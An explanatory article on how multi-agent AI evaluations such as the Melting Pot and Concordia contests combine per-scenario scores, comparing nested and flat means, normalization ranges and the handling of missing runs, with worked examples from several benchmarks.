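# Combining scores from many scenarios in multi-agent evaluations, and what averaging conceals

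## What does a multi-agent evaluation score?

A multi-agent evaluation tests AI agents in an environment they share with other agents, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Researchers use these evaluations to study bargaining, the management of shared resources and the provision of public goods, which cannot be studied by testing an agent alone. Because an agent may do well with one set of partners and badly with another, evaluators place it in many situations, measure its reward in each, and usually report the combined result as one number.

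Much of the vocabulary comes from Melting Pot, a suite of game-like simulations that DeepMind built for agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward (reinforcement learning). *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) defines a scenario as a substrate plus a background population. The organisers of public contests in 2023 and 2024 used the same scheme, and in the second they extended it to agents that run on a large language model.

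### Substrates, co-players and scenarios

The *substrate* is the layout, rules and rewards of the environment, without the other players. Clean Up, one of the Melting Pot substrates, is a game for seven players. A player earns one point for each apple it collects in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a nearby river at a constant rate. The apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and beyond a certain level of pollution they stop growing. Players can remove pollution only at short range, so a player has to leave the orchard and stop collecting apples to clean the river. Everyone gains from a clean river, but each player earns more if somebody else does the cleaning. Players can also zap one another with a beam that removes the target from the game for 50 steps.

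The agents under test are the *focal population*, and the co-players that the evaluators supply are the *background population*. Focal agents may train on the substrate for as long as their designers like, but they first meet the background players in the test. A *scenario* is one test situation, made up of a substrate, a set of background players, and a number of places for focal agents.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a Clean Up scenario in which four focal players share the game with three free riders, who collect apples whenever they appear and never clean. A good solution is for all four focal players to clean at once, because the apples then grow so fast that the free riders cannot eat them all before the cleaners get back to the orchard. This is hard to learn. Even an agent trained on this very scenario for a billion steps did no better than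 one that chose actions at random.

An *episode* is one run of a scenario from start to finish. Suppose that in one episode the four focal players collect 30, 25, 15 and 10 apples, while the three free riders collect 90 between them. The *per-capita return* is the total reward of the focal players divided by their number, here 80 / 4 = 20. The free riders' 90 apples do not enter into it. For a game of N players, m of them focal, Leibo and colleagues write it as

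R̄ = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

where the sum runs over all N players, Rᵢ is the total reward of player i, and cᵢ equals 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player. The expectation E covers chance events in the game and the random draw of players, and evaluators estimate it by averaging over several episodes. One might instead have added up the rewards of everybody present. Agapiou and colleagues rejected that as a general measure because the suite includes zero-sum games, where the total is always zero.

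A scenario is in *resident mode* when focal players outnumber background players, as they do among the free riders, and in *visitor mode* when they are the minority. One visitor scenario in Clean Up puts three focal players among four altruists, who spend much of their time cleaning and do not react if the focal players only eat. A focal player who cleans here wastes its effort, so cleaning lowers its score among altruists, although it raises its score among free riders. In another scenario, six focal players meet a single reciprocator, which cleans only while at least two other players are cleaning. All of these scenarios have the same map and rules, but the best behaviour differs in each.

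Leibo and colleagues explain the need for both modes with the example of a maker of self-driving cars. The firm does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, and a driving style that does no harm in a few cars may cause trouble in thousands. A population also cannot rely on a fixed division of labour, because the evaluators draw each focal player from it independently. If a team trains two dedicated cleaners and five dedicated harvesters, the draw may select four harvesters to play with the free riders. To succeed, a population needs members who can do either job as the situation requires.

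The background players are mostly trained bots. Their designers choose a behaviour and reward a bot for game events associated with it. If a single reward is too crude, they combine several learned behaviours with a short script ("if others are cleaning, clean"). They then test the candidates with other bots for 10 to 30 episodes and discard any that do not behave as intended. The variety of co-players in a suite is therefore limited to behaviours its designers thought of and managed to train.

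### The contests of 2023 and 2024

The Melting Pot Contest formed part of NeurIPS 2023, a large machine-learning conference. In its announcement, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, the organisers undertook to rank entrants by average per-capita return across resident and visitor scenarios. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, report how they carried this out. They chose four substrates and published 22 scenarios for development:

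| Substrate | Players | Public scenarios | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | 3 | Berries ripen faster when one colour dominates, but players prefer different colours |
| Clean Up | 7 | 9 | Everyone needs a clean river, and cleaning costs time in the orchard |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | 6 | Players gather "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, which determine the payoffs when two of them meet |
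| Territory: Rooms | 9 | 4 | Players claim walls and can eliminate their neighbours for good |

According to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, each team submitted one population per substrate, and that population played all of the substrate's scenarios. The organisers built 51 more scenarios for the final ranking and kept them hidden. These came from the same general classes as the public ones but differed in mode, the numbers of focal and background players, or the mixture of co-players. The substrates stayed the same, so the contest tested whether agents could cope with new partners in a familiar environment.

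Teams first worked against the public scenarios, with 4 episodes per submission. In a ten-day practice phase, they received scores on 12 of the hidden scenarios, three from each substrate, with 20 episodes. For the final evaluation, each of the 23 remaining teams picked up to three of its earlier submissions. The organisers ran these on all 51 scenarios, with 80 episodes per submission, and counted each team's best submission. The larger number of episodes was meant to reduce the effect of luck.

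The Concordia Contest of 2024 used text instead of pixels. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* likens the setting to a tabletop role-playing game. Agents state in ordinary language what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) lists five substrates, in which merchants haggle over fruit, friends try to agree on a pub, workers decide whether to strike, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants play a series of small games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The organisers also varied the time, the place and the number of characters, and evaluated agents on 14 held-out scenarios. Twenty-five teams submitted final agents.

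All of those agents ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Entrants wrote only the scaffolding, which is the code that stores an agent's memory, prepares its observations and writes its prompts. Sharing one model kept teams with larger budgets from buying a better one, and it means that differences in score reflect differences in scaffolding. However, the results cover only ways of steering one small model from 2024, and Smith and colleagues list the use of a single model among their limitations.

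A Concordia score is also harder to define than a count of apples. Smith and colleagues write it as s(G, π), the score of focal strategy π in scenario G. In their formal account, it depends on the share of agents who play jointly cooperative strategies. According to their appendix, a language model served as the reward model and scored agents on the outcomes in each environment. For the main ranking, they converted the scores into Elo ratings, which are based on pairwise wins and losses, and then held a final round among the leading agents.

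### From a table of scores to a single number

Raw returns from different substrates do not share a unit. An apple in Clean Up is worth 1, while a berry of the preferred colour in Allelopathic Harvest is worth 2, and episodes differ in how much there is to collect. Evaluators therefore rescale returns before combining them. AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update* describes how the Melting Pot Contest does this. In each scenario, the lowest return among the reference agents is set to 0 and the highest to 1, so an entrant that beats all the reference agents scores above 1. The *scenario score* is the per-capita return in a scenario, averaged over episodes and put on a common scale like this one.

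The scenario scores form a table with one row per agent and one column per scenario. For the final of the Melting Pot Contest, the table had 23 rows and 51 columns, or 1,173 scores. The small table below has the same layout, with real scenarios but invented scores.

| Agent | Clean Up: free-riding visitors | Clean Up: visit to altruists | Prisoner's Dilemma: visit to unconditional cooperators | Territory: visit from an aggressor |
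|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

People want a single number from such a table for several purposes, which may require different rules. Contest organisers need a ranking because they award prizes ($10,000 in the Melting Pot Contest). Their rule only has to be public, apply equally to everyone and produce few ties. If every column counts equally, A wins with an average of 0.90, ahead of B with 0.75 and C with 0.65.

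Someone choosing a system for actual use, by contrast, knows something about where it will work. If free riders are common there, C may be the better choice even though it ranks last. They may also care about people and agents outside the focal population. For practical applications, Agapiou and colleagues recommend secondary measures, such as the return of the background players, as a sign of how the agents might affect humans. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments with three language models in three social dilemmas, with populations of up to hundreds of agents. When strategies spread by simulated cultural evolution, larger groups settled into mostly selfish behaviour and low welfare in all three games. The paper warns developers that a model can rank highly on standard evaluations and still destabilise cooperation when many copies interact,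 in which case a high rank is a poor reason to deploy it at scale.

A researcher may want to use the number to predict how an agent will do in an untested scenario. That works only as far as the tested scenarios resemble the new one, and it may require more than one number. Trivedi and colleagues labelled each scenario by its demands, such as defence or flexibility, and used the labels to predict scores. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) extended this analysis of the contest by profiling the populations' prosocial abilities.

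A regulator or a cautious operator may only want to know whether an agent meets a minimum standard. Suppose the standard is 0.6 in every scenario. B passes, A fails among the free riders, and C fails in two of the other columns. The three averages don't show this. Trivedi and colleagues report that 8 of the 23 teams scored above 1.0, the level of the best baseline, but that threshold applies to the average. A team could clear it even with some very low scores among its 51.

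### Cooperative intelligence as an average over scenarios

Behind the contest's single number stood a definition of what the organisers wanted to measure. Informally, Trivedi and colleagues count an agent as cooperatively intelligent to the extent that it can get what it wants by means that raise social welfare as well, and can do so in many environments and with many kinds of partner. They took the form of this from an older proposal by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who defined intelligence in general as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

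CI(F) = ∫ R̄(F(M) | S) dP(S)

Here F is the entrant's training method, which takes a substrate M and produces a focal population F(M). S is a scenario, R̄ is the focal population's per-capita return in that scenario, and P is a probability distribution over scenarios. Cooperative intelligence is the expected per-capita return in a scenario drawn at random from P. With a finite list of scenarios, the integral becomes a weighted sum, p₁R̄₁ + p₂R̄₂ + …, where the weights are the scenarios' probabilities and add up to 1.

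Social welfare is prominent in the informal definition but does not appear in the formula. Trivedi and colleagues define it as the sum of all players' returns and account for it through the choice of scenarios. P covers only scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting welfare. This condition is fairly weak, since an agent may also be able to get a high return in other ways. Four focal players who keep zapping the free riders out of the orchard could raise their own score whether or not the whole group is better off. Smith and colleagues set a stricter requirement for Concordia, where a focal agent should do well if and only if it takes up opportunities for mutual gain. Whether a given set of scenarios meets either condition has to be determined empirically.

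The definition also leaves P open. Apart from the condition on welfare, Trivedi and colleagues say only that the scenarios should be interesting for research on cooperation, and they don't assign probabilities to them. Yet these probabilities can change the ranking even when every agent behaves the same way in each scenario. If each scenario in the small table has a probability of one quarter, the order is A, B, C. If the free-rider scenario has a probability of one half and the other three have one sixth each, C comes first with 0.77, followed by B with 0.73 and A with 0.63. In the contest, the organisers in effect set the probabilities when they decided which 51 scenarios to build and how to average the scores across scenarios and substrates.

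## How much does each scenario count when averages are nested?

The organisers of the Melting Pot Contest averaged a population's scores over the scenarios of its substrate, then averaged the four substrate scores to get the figure that determined the ranking (AIcrowd, 2023). AIcrowd says they averaged by substrate because the substrates have different numbers of scenarios.

A *group* is a set of scenarios whose scores the evaluators average first, in this case all the scenarios on one substrate. A *nested mean* is the average of these group averages, with every group counting equally. The simplest alternative is the *flat mean*, the average of all scenario scores without grouping.

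In the contest report, Trivedi and colleagues write that they averaged scores "across scenarios and substrates", which could describe either kind of mean. AIcrowd's account is the better guide because it spells out both steps.

### From the formula to the weights

Suppose there are G groups, group g contains n_g scenarios, and x_gs is an agent's score in scenario s of group g. The nested mean is

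F = (1/G) Σ_g (1/n_g) Σ_s x_gs

If we multiply this out, each score x_gs appears once, with the factor 1/(G·n_g). This factor is the scenario's *effective weight*, its share of the final score. If an agent improves by 0.1 in one scenario, its final score rises by 0.1 times that weight. Under the flat mean, every scenario has the weight 1/N, where N is the total number of scenarios across all groups.

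The weights also serve as the scenario probabilities that the contest's definition of cooperative intelligence did not specify. The flat mean is the expected score when someone draws a scenario at random from the full list. The nested mean is the expected score when they first draw a substrate at random and then draw one of its scenarios at random.

For the 22 public scenarios of the Melting Pot Contest, the two rules give these weights:

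| Substrate | Scenarios | One scenario, nested | One scenario, flat | Whole substrate, nested | Whole substrate, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest | 3 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 25% | 13.6% |
| Clean Up | 9 | 2.8% | 4.5% | 25% | 40.9% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4.2% | 4.5% | 25% | 27.3% |
| Territory | 4 | 6.25% | 4.5% | 25% | 18.2% |

Under the nested mean, one Allelopathic Harvest scenario counts as much as three Clean Up scenarios. A team that improves by 0.3 when its agents visit a population of red-berry planters adds 0.025 to its total. To gain as much from a single Clean Up scenario, it would have to improve by 0.9, which is nearly the whole distance between the worst and the best reference agent. (These weights apply to scores that are already on a common scale, and the choice of scale has its own effect on how far a scenario can move the total.)

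The weights in the final ranking depend on how many of the 51 held-out scenarios belonged to each substrate, but Trivedi and colleagues report only the total. If the split was as even as possible, with 13, 13, 13 and 12 scenarios, each scenario counted for about 2% and the two rules gave almost the same weights. If the organisers instead kept the proportions of the public set, the substrates had about 7, 21, 14 and 9 scenarios. One Allelopathic Harvest scenario then counted for 3.6% and one Clean Up scenario for 1.2%. The organisers planned to release all the scenarios in Melting Pot's public code repository, where it should be possible to check the split.

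The practice phase had three scenarios from each substrate, so each of the 12 scenarios had a weight of 8.3% under either rule. The nested mean has a practical advantage in a contest with several phases, because each substrate makes up a quarter of the score in every phase. Under a flat mean, Clean Up would have made up 41% of the score in development and 25% in practice. A team whose score changed between the two phases could not have told whether its agents had coped worse with the hidden co-players or whether the mixture of substrates had changed.

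### Three agents and two winners

A small example shows how much the choice of mean can matter. Substrate X has six scenarios and substrate Y has two. Agent P scores 0.6 in all eight scenarios. Agent Q scores well in X and very poorly in Y, and agent R does the reverse.

| Agent | Each of 6 scenarios in X | Each of 2 scenarios in Y | Flat mean | Nested mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
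| Q | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.625 | 0.45 |
| R | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Q ranks first and R last under the flat mean, but the nested mean reverses their positions. The flat mean gives each of the eight scenarios a weight of 12.5%, so the six in X make up 75% of the score. The nested mean gives X and Y 50% each, so each scenario in X has a weight of 8.3% and each of the two in Y has a weight of 25%.

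P, the steady agent, is second both times. If X has total weight w, Q scores 0.1 + 0.7w, R scores 0.95 − 0.6w, and P scores 0.6 whatever w is. Q is ahead of P when w is above 71%, and R is ahead of P when w is below 58%. P therefore leads only when X has between 58% and 71% of the weight, and the two standard rules give X weights on either side of that range. Even within the range, P leads because neither Q's good substrate nor R's has enough weight, not because the average gives credit for steadiness.

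There is also a formula for the gap between the two means. If m_g is an agent's average in group g and n̄ is the average number of scenarios per group, then

flat mean − nested mean = Cov(n_g, m_g) / n̄

The covariance is positive if the agent tends to do better in larger groups and negative if it tends to do better in smaller ones. For Q, the covariance is 0.7 and the average group has four scenarios, so the gap is 0.7/4 = 0.175, the difference between 0.625 and 0.45. The two means agree for every agent if all groups are the same size. They also agree for an agent like P, which does equally well in large and small groups. The ranking can change only if the groups differ in size and the agents differ in how well they do in the large ones.

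### The case for equal group weights

The main argument for the nested mean is that the number of scenarios in a group is often an accident of design. Five of the nine public Clean Up scenarios involve reciprocators. In four of them, the focal agents' visitors are a single reciprocator, a "nice" one, a "suspicious" one, or two suspicious ones. In the fifth, the focal agents visit a group of suspicious reciprocators. Once designers have a bot that reciprocates, adding a variant presumably takes little work. It seems unlikely that anyone decided that reciprocators in Clean Up should matter more than the whole of Territory. Yet a flat mean gives them 22.7% of the score and Territory 18.2%, whereas the nested mean gives them 13.9% and Territory 25%.

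Suppose the evaluators in the example add a near-copy of every scenario in X, and each agent scores the same in the copy as in the original. X now has 12 scenarios and Y still has two. Q's flat mean rises from 0.625 to 0.70 and R's falls from 0.50 to 0.44, although the evaluators have learned nothing new about either agent. The nested means do not change.

The nested mean fixes the weight of each group, but copies can still change the balance inside it. If a group has two scenarios with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, its average is 0.5. Adding a copy of the second scenario lowers the average to 0.4. In Clean Up, the one public scenario with free riders makes up a ninth of the substrate score, while the five with reciprocators make up more than half. The organisers could have added another level by averaging first within each type of co-player. With four types (altruists, free riders, turn-takers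 and reciprocators), the free-rider scenario's overall weight would have been 6.25% instead of 2.8%, and each reciprocator scenario's would have been 1.25%.

The Melting Pot Contest had a further reason to weight substrates equally. Each substrate had its own population, so with equal weights each population contributed a quarter of the final score. Raising any population's average by 0.1 added 0.025 to a team's score. With a flat mean over the public set, the same improvement would have added 0.041 in Clean Up and 0.014 in Allelopathic Harvest, and teams short of time or computing power would have had good reason to neglect substrates with fewer scenarios.

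### The case against: someone has to draw the groups

The evaluators choose the groups, just as they choose the number of scenarios, and their grouping can put any of the three agents first without changing any scores. Suppose they decide that X is really two substrates and divide it into two groups of three. Each of the three groups then has a third of the weight, and the nested means are 0.60 for P, 0.57 for Q and 0.55 for R. P, the steady agent, now wins because X has two thirds of the weight. If the evaluators leave X whole and divide Y into two groups of one scenario each, R wins with 0.75, and Q drops to 0.33. If they put all eight scenarios in a single group, the result is the flat mean, and Q wins.

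The flat mean is no more neutral than the nested mean, because it is the nested mean with either all scenarios in one group or each scenario in its own group.

Real benchmarks offer several plausible ways to group scenarios. In the Melting Pot Contest, one could group the 22 public scenarios by mode instead of by substrate. Each of the 12 visitor scenarios would then have a weight of 4.2%, and each of the 10 resident scenarios 5%. Clean Up would make up 42% of the total, slightly more than under the flat mean and far more than the 25% it has when scenarios are grouped by substrate. But grouping by substrate puts 57% of the weight on visitor scenarios. To balance both substrates and modes, an evaluator has to nest twice, by substrate and then by mode. The only resident scenario in Allelopathic Harvest would then make up 12.5% of the final score, five times as much as a resident scenario in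 Clean Up.

A second objection is that equal group weights may discard the designers' judgement, since they may have built more scenarios for a substrate because it has more kinds of partner worth meeting. This objection has some force where the designers chose the numbers deliberately. But if they think one substrate matters more, they can state a larger weight for it, which is easier to examine and dispute than a weight set implicitly by the number of scenarios.

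Nesting also reduces precision. Each scenario in a small group has a large weight, so its chance errors and any faults in its bots have a large effect on the total. If the errors in the scenario scores are independent and of similar size, the variance of the total is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For the 22 public scenarios, this sum is 0.045 under the flat mean and 0.054 under the nested mean, which makes the nested mean about as precise as a flat mean of 18 or 19 scenarios. In the example with X and Y, the nested mean of eight scenarios is as precise as a flat mean of six. These losses are modest, but the loss grows as the group sizes become more uneven, and it would be severe if a large group were averaged with a group of one.

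### How recent benchmarks set the weights

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states the nested rule clearly, although the agents it tests work alone. It evaluates commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex on 94 tasks developed with seven companies and sorted into six occupational domains. It averages scores within each domain and then averages the six results, so each domain has the same influence regardless of its number of tasks. Human resources, software engineering and technology research have 11 tasks each, healthcare has 16, finance has 22 and procurement has 23. One human resources task therefore makes up 1.5% of the overall score and one procurement task 0.7%, whereas each would make up 1.1% under a flat mean.

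The procurement domain shows why one might want a nested mean. Of its 23 tasks, 20 are of a single type, in which an agent must find the cheapest way to meet a set of requirements, for example with a spreadsheet of 2,000 circuit boards. These 20 tasks would make up 21% of a flat mean. They make up 14.5% of the nested mean, which is still a large share for one type of problem.

Lu and colleagues took their domains from O\*NET, the occupational classification of the US Department of Labor. Using an outside classification makes it harder to choose groups to suit a result, but it leaves other decisions open, such as whether to split a domain. The finance domain combines 14 research reports, 5 critiques of start-up pitches and 3 tasks that involve extracting figures from company accounts. Splitting it into these three types would bring the number of groups to eight and raise the weight of each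 extraction task from 0.8% to 4.2%. Configurations that use Codex would benefit because their scores on the extraction tasks are almost perfect.

Lu and colleagues publish domain scores for 14 combinations of product and language model, from which the flat means can be calculated. Replacing the nested mean with the flat mean doesn't change the order of the 14. The totals, on a scale from 0 to 100, change by between −1.3 and +3.0 points, and the largest change is for Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, which rises from 61.9 to 64.9. Near the bottom of the ranking, Codex with Kimi K2.5 leads Claude Code with MiniMax M2.5 by 2.2 points under the nested mean but by less than 0.1 under the flat mean.

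Lu and colleagues also weighted the domains by the estimated cost of having people do the work in each, and this third set of weights does change the order. Codex with Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher than Claude Code with Gemini 3 Pro on average, by 53.5 to 50.8, and also leads under the flat mean. But it falls behind by estimated value, with $86,000–129,000 against $89,000–133,000. Lu and colleagues conclude that a company should weight the domains according to its own mix of work. For a buyer who knows that mix, such a weighting is more useful than either mean.

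Not every recent benchmark gives its groups equal weight. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven language models on 36 long research and engineering tasks, again with agents that work alone. The tasks come from four families with 7, 15, 10 and 4 members. The overall scores match a flat mean over the tasks, so the smallest family, GPU programming, has 11% of the weight. It also has the lowest scores. If the families had equal weight, its share would be 25%, and the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would drop from 0.50 to 0.47, but the total for Claude Opus 4.7 only from 0.74 to 0.73. The seven models would again stay in the same order.

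In both of these benchmarks, the choice between a flat and a nested mean changes the totals but not the ranking. This is probably because systems that are strong in one group tend to be strong in most of the others, unlike Q and R. That pattern may not hold in multi-agent evaluations. The leading teams in the Melting Pot Contest had very uneven results across the substrates, and the ranking of such agents is much more sensitive to the weights.

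Designers can avoid choosing between the two means by making all groups the same size. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this with 24 games in which language models have partly common and partly conflicting interests, divided into four levels of six. Level 1 has one-off encounters between two players, Level 2 has repeated dealings, Level 3 has group dilemmas such as whether to contribute to a public good, and Level 4 has games with hidden roles or private information. Each game has a weight of about 4.2% whether one averages over all the games at once or first averages within each level.

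Even when groups are equal in size, the parts of a score can carry different weights in different games. Xie and colleagues score each model from three angles: what it does, how it explains its decisions, and what it says to the other players. By default, the three count equally, and the third is dropped when the rules forbid messages. Actions therefore count for a third of the score in games with communication and half in games without. To test the effect of these weights, they recalculated the ranking with four other sets, including one in which only actions counted. Kendall's correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.85 and 0.93, and the top three models stayed the same. Models built for extended reasoning moved the most, and they did better when only actions counted because their communication was weak.

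Co-players raise a similar issue. Xie and colleagues pair each model with every type of opponent in their pool and run 50 episodes per pairing, with and without communication. A plain average over those episodes counts each type of opponent equally, however common it would be outside the benchmark.

Levels can still count unequally in the finer results. Xie and colleagues also describe each model by a set of traits, and they average each trait over the games in which they can measure it. If they could measure a trait in all six games of Level 4 but only two games of Level 1, Level 4 would have three times Level 1's weight. Their code has an option to balance the levels, but by default it weights every game equally.

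### When some runs are missing

A run can fail because a program crashes, a time limit expires, or a language model's provider stops responding. If evaluators average all the completed runs together, the tasks with the most completed runs have the most weight. Nesting prevents this. For scores that describe how an agent went about its work, Li and colleagues first average the valid runs of each task (at most three), then give every task the same weight. Suppose an agent completes three runs of one task, scoring 0.9 on each, and one run of another, scoring 0.3. The average of the four runs is 0.75, but the average of the two tasks is 0.6.

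The same holds one level up, when a whole scenario is missing. Suppose agent Q has no result for one of the two scenarios in Y, where it is weak. Its flat mean over the remaining seven scenarios rises from 0.625 to 0.70. The same gap would lower the flat mean of R, which is strong in Y, from 0.50 to 0.44. Both agents' nested means stay the same because the other scenario in Y stands in for the missing one. But that scenario now makes up half of the final score, and this works well only if the two scenarios are much alike. If both are missing, an evaluator who averages over the remaining groups will give Q a score of 0.80, the highest in the table.

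All of this assumes that a run is missing for reasons unrelated to the agent. If an agent runs out of time because it plans badly, the failure is part of its performance, and leaving the run out makes the agent look better than it is. Scoring every missing run as zero avoids that, but it penalizes an agent when the evaluators' equipment fails. Li and colleagues try to separate the two cases when they score how reliably an agent carries out its ideas. An attempt that produces broken code gets a zero, but a build that fails because the compiler is unavailable does not lower the score.

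AIcrowd announced that if one or two of a team's three selected submissions to the Melting Pot Contest failed with an error, the organisers would rank the team on those that ran, and might contact the team if the error looked easy to fix. Only the best submission counted, so a crash could remove a team's best result but could not lower the score of a submission that had run properly.

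## How does the scale of each scenario change its weight?

A scenario's influence on the total also depends on its scale, which determines how many points of reward an agent needs to raise its scenario score by 0.1.

The designers of a substrate choose how many points players can earn in it. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players share 348 berry plants for 2,000 steps. At the ripening rates Agapiou and colleagues give, players could average about 25 berries each if the three colours stay evenly mixed, and about 75 if the whole field is one colour. Multiplying every reward and penalty in this game by ten would not change what players ought to do, but it would give the substrate ten times the influence on an average of raw returns.

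Returns also differ between scenarios on the same substrate. In Clean Up, an agent visiting a group of altruists has plenty of apples to collect, while agents who share the map with three free riders may get almost nothing. Evaluators therefore usually rescale scores separately for each scenario.

### The range acts as a weight

Most methods of rescaling have the form

x = (R − a)/b

where R is the per-capita return, a is the return that earns a score of 0, and b is the range, meaning the number of raw points between a score of 0 and a score of 1. If scenario s has the effective weight w_s, the final scores of two agents i and j differ by

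F_i − F_j = Σ_s (w_s/b_s)(R_is − R_js)

The zero point a drops out because it shifts both agents' scores by the same amount, so moving it cannot change a ranking by mean score, whether the mean is flat or nested. The range b still matters because each raw point in scenario s has weight w_s/b_s. Halving the range therefore doubles the scenario's influence on the ranking.

Suppose evaluators test a set of reference agents, called baselines, and rescale each scenario so that the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 1. In two scenarios, the worst baseline gets 10 points, but the best gets 12 in the first and 110 in the second. An entrant that gets 14 points in both has a rescaled score of (14 − 10)/(12 − 10) = 2.0 in the first and (14 − 10)/(110 − 10) = 0.04 in the second. With equal weights, the first scenario adds fifty times as much to the entrant's total.

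That may be reasonable if 2 extra points in the first scenario are as hard to get as 100 in the second. But baselines can also lie close together because none of them learned to play the scenario, and an entrant that does learn it may then score far above 1. How much a scenario affects the ranking depends on how much the entrants' returns vary relative to the range. If the returns have standard deviation σ_s, the scenario spreads the entrants' totals by w_s·σ_s/b_s. Two scenarios with the same nominal weight spread the totals equally only if σ_s/b_s is the same in both.

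When the range runs from the worst baseline to the best, a change in the worst baseline alters both a and b. Agapiou and colleagues describe an example in Coins, another Melting Pot substrate. Most agents get about zero if they defect and large positive returns if they cooperate, but the random agent gets a large negative return. The trained agents looked good by comparison, although none had learned to cooperate.

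Suppose the worst baseline is a random agent that gets −200, and the best baseline gets 10. An agent that gets 0 then has a normalized score of 200/210 = 0.95. If the worst baseline had got −10 instead, the same agent would score 0.5, and each raw point would count about ten times as much. One very bad baseline therefore makes every other agent look good and leaves the scenario with little influence on the ranking.

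### Where the bounds come from

Melting Pot 2.0 takes its bounds from the learning algorithms under comparison, a random agent, and an *exploiter*, which trains directly on the test scenario to maximise its own return. Agapiou and colleagues intended the random agent and the exploiter as rough lower and upper bounds, and in most scenarios they are.

There are many exceptions, however. Agapiou and colleagues list 16 scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than the random agent, although a replacement with a different architecture did well in five of them. In one cooking scenario, the trained agents got in the way of the competent bots, so the random agent, which stayed clear of them, beat all the others.

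Leibo and colleagues had already found two reasons why exploiters fail. Some background players are too strong for an agent to learn by playing against them from the start, whereas agents that train against each other meet opponents that improve at the same pace. In games like Clean Up, success requires cooperation, but the exploiter pursues only its own reward. They suggest that exploiters that share their rewards might provide a better upper bound.

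In scenarios where the exploiter fails, one of the algorithms under test usually gets a score of 1. That score means only that the algorithm did better than a few others, and Agapiou and colleagues warn that the scores then look artificially high.

Smith and colleagues scaled the scores in the Concordia Contest using each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum. This keeps every score between 0 and 1, whoever takes part. It also makes the average of 0.426 across agents fairly easy to interpret, since it means that agents got, on average, a little over two fifths of the way from the worst possible result to the best.

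Scaling scores by the theoretical minimum and maximum returns can still leave a scenario with little influence, because agents may be unable to reach those extremes. Suppose returns can in principle run from 0 to 100, but with the given co-players even a poor strategy gets 40 and no strategy gets more than 50. All scaled scores lie between 0.4 and 0.5, so the scenario can move two agents' averages apart by at most a tenth of its nominal weight. Scaling by theoretical bounds doesn't make scenarios equally difficult either. Smith and colleagues found low average scores in most Concordia scenarios but nearly 0.9 in one. They based the main ranking on Elo because randomised settings made the raw scores hard to compare.

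A third way to set bounds is to use the entrants' own scores, so that the best entrant in each scenario gets 1 and the worst gets 0. No scenario can then produce extreme scores, but a score of 1 may still stand for a poor performance. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) discuss this method among others in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, using Atari 2600 games that an agent plays alone. One of their learning agents got 1.0 in the game Venture, although none of the agents came close to a human player.

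This method also lets a newcomer change the order of two agents whose own results stay the same. Suppose D, E and F compete in two scenarios, and G joins later:

| Agent | Return in scenario 1 | Return in scenario 2 | Mean score before G joins | Mean score after G joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 | 25 | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| E | 8 | 26 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F | 0 | 24 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| G | 5 | 6 | – | 0.25 |

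E is ahead at first because its one-point lead in scenario 2 is half of that scenario's range. G's poor result widens the range from 2 points to 20, which reduces E's normalized lead from 0.5 to 0.05 and puts D ahead. The Melting Pot Contest avoided this problem by taking its bounds from a fixed set of baselines, so no team could affect another team's score.

### How one Atari game decided an average

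Bellemare and colleagues compared five learning agents on 55 games. The agents used the same learning algorithm but described the game's state differently. BASS, for example, recorded which colours appeared where on the screen, and LSH compressed the screen image using random projections.

One way to make the scores comparable was to divide them by the score of an agent that plays at random. This inflates scores when the random agent scores close to 0, as in Freeway, where learning agents with 10 to 20 points got rescaled scores in the thousands. Bellemare and colleagues therefore also tried rescaling by the range of scores from 37 simple policies, one of which acted at random while the others always or nearly always repeated a single action.

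A set of baselines is safer than a single reference, but it did not help in Zaxxon, a shooting game in which the best of the 37 policies averaged only 2 points. The table shows the paper's raw Zaxxon scores and the rescaled scores calculated from them.

| Agent | Raw score | Score on the baseline range (0 to 2) | Score on the range of the five agents (70 to 3,365) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSH | 3,365 | 1,683 | 1.00 |
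| BASS | 2,069 | 1,035 | 0.61 |
| Basic | 1,392 | 696 | 0.40 |
| RAM | 304 | 152 | 0.07 |
| DISCO | 70 | 35 | 0.00 |

On the baseline range, where 1 is the distance between the scores of the worst and the best simple policy, LSH leads BASS by 648 in Zaxxon. To match LSH's average, BASS would have to beat it by 12 in each of the other 54 games. Bellemare and colleagues report that LSH looked far superior to the other agents on average, entirely because of Zaxxon. In game-by-game significance tests, LSH did better than BASS in 17 games and worse in 36.

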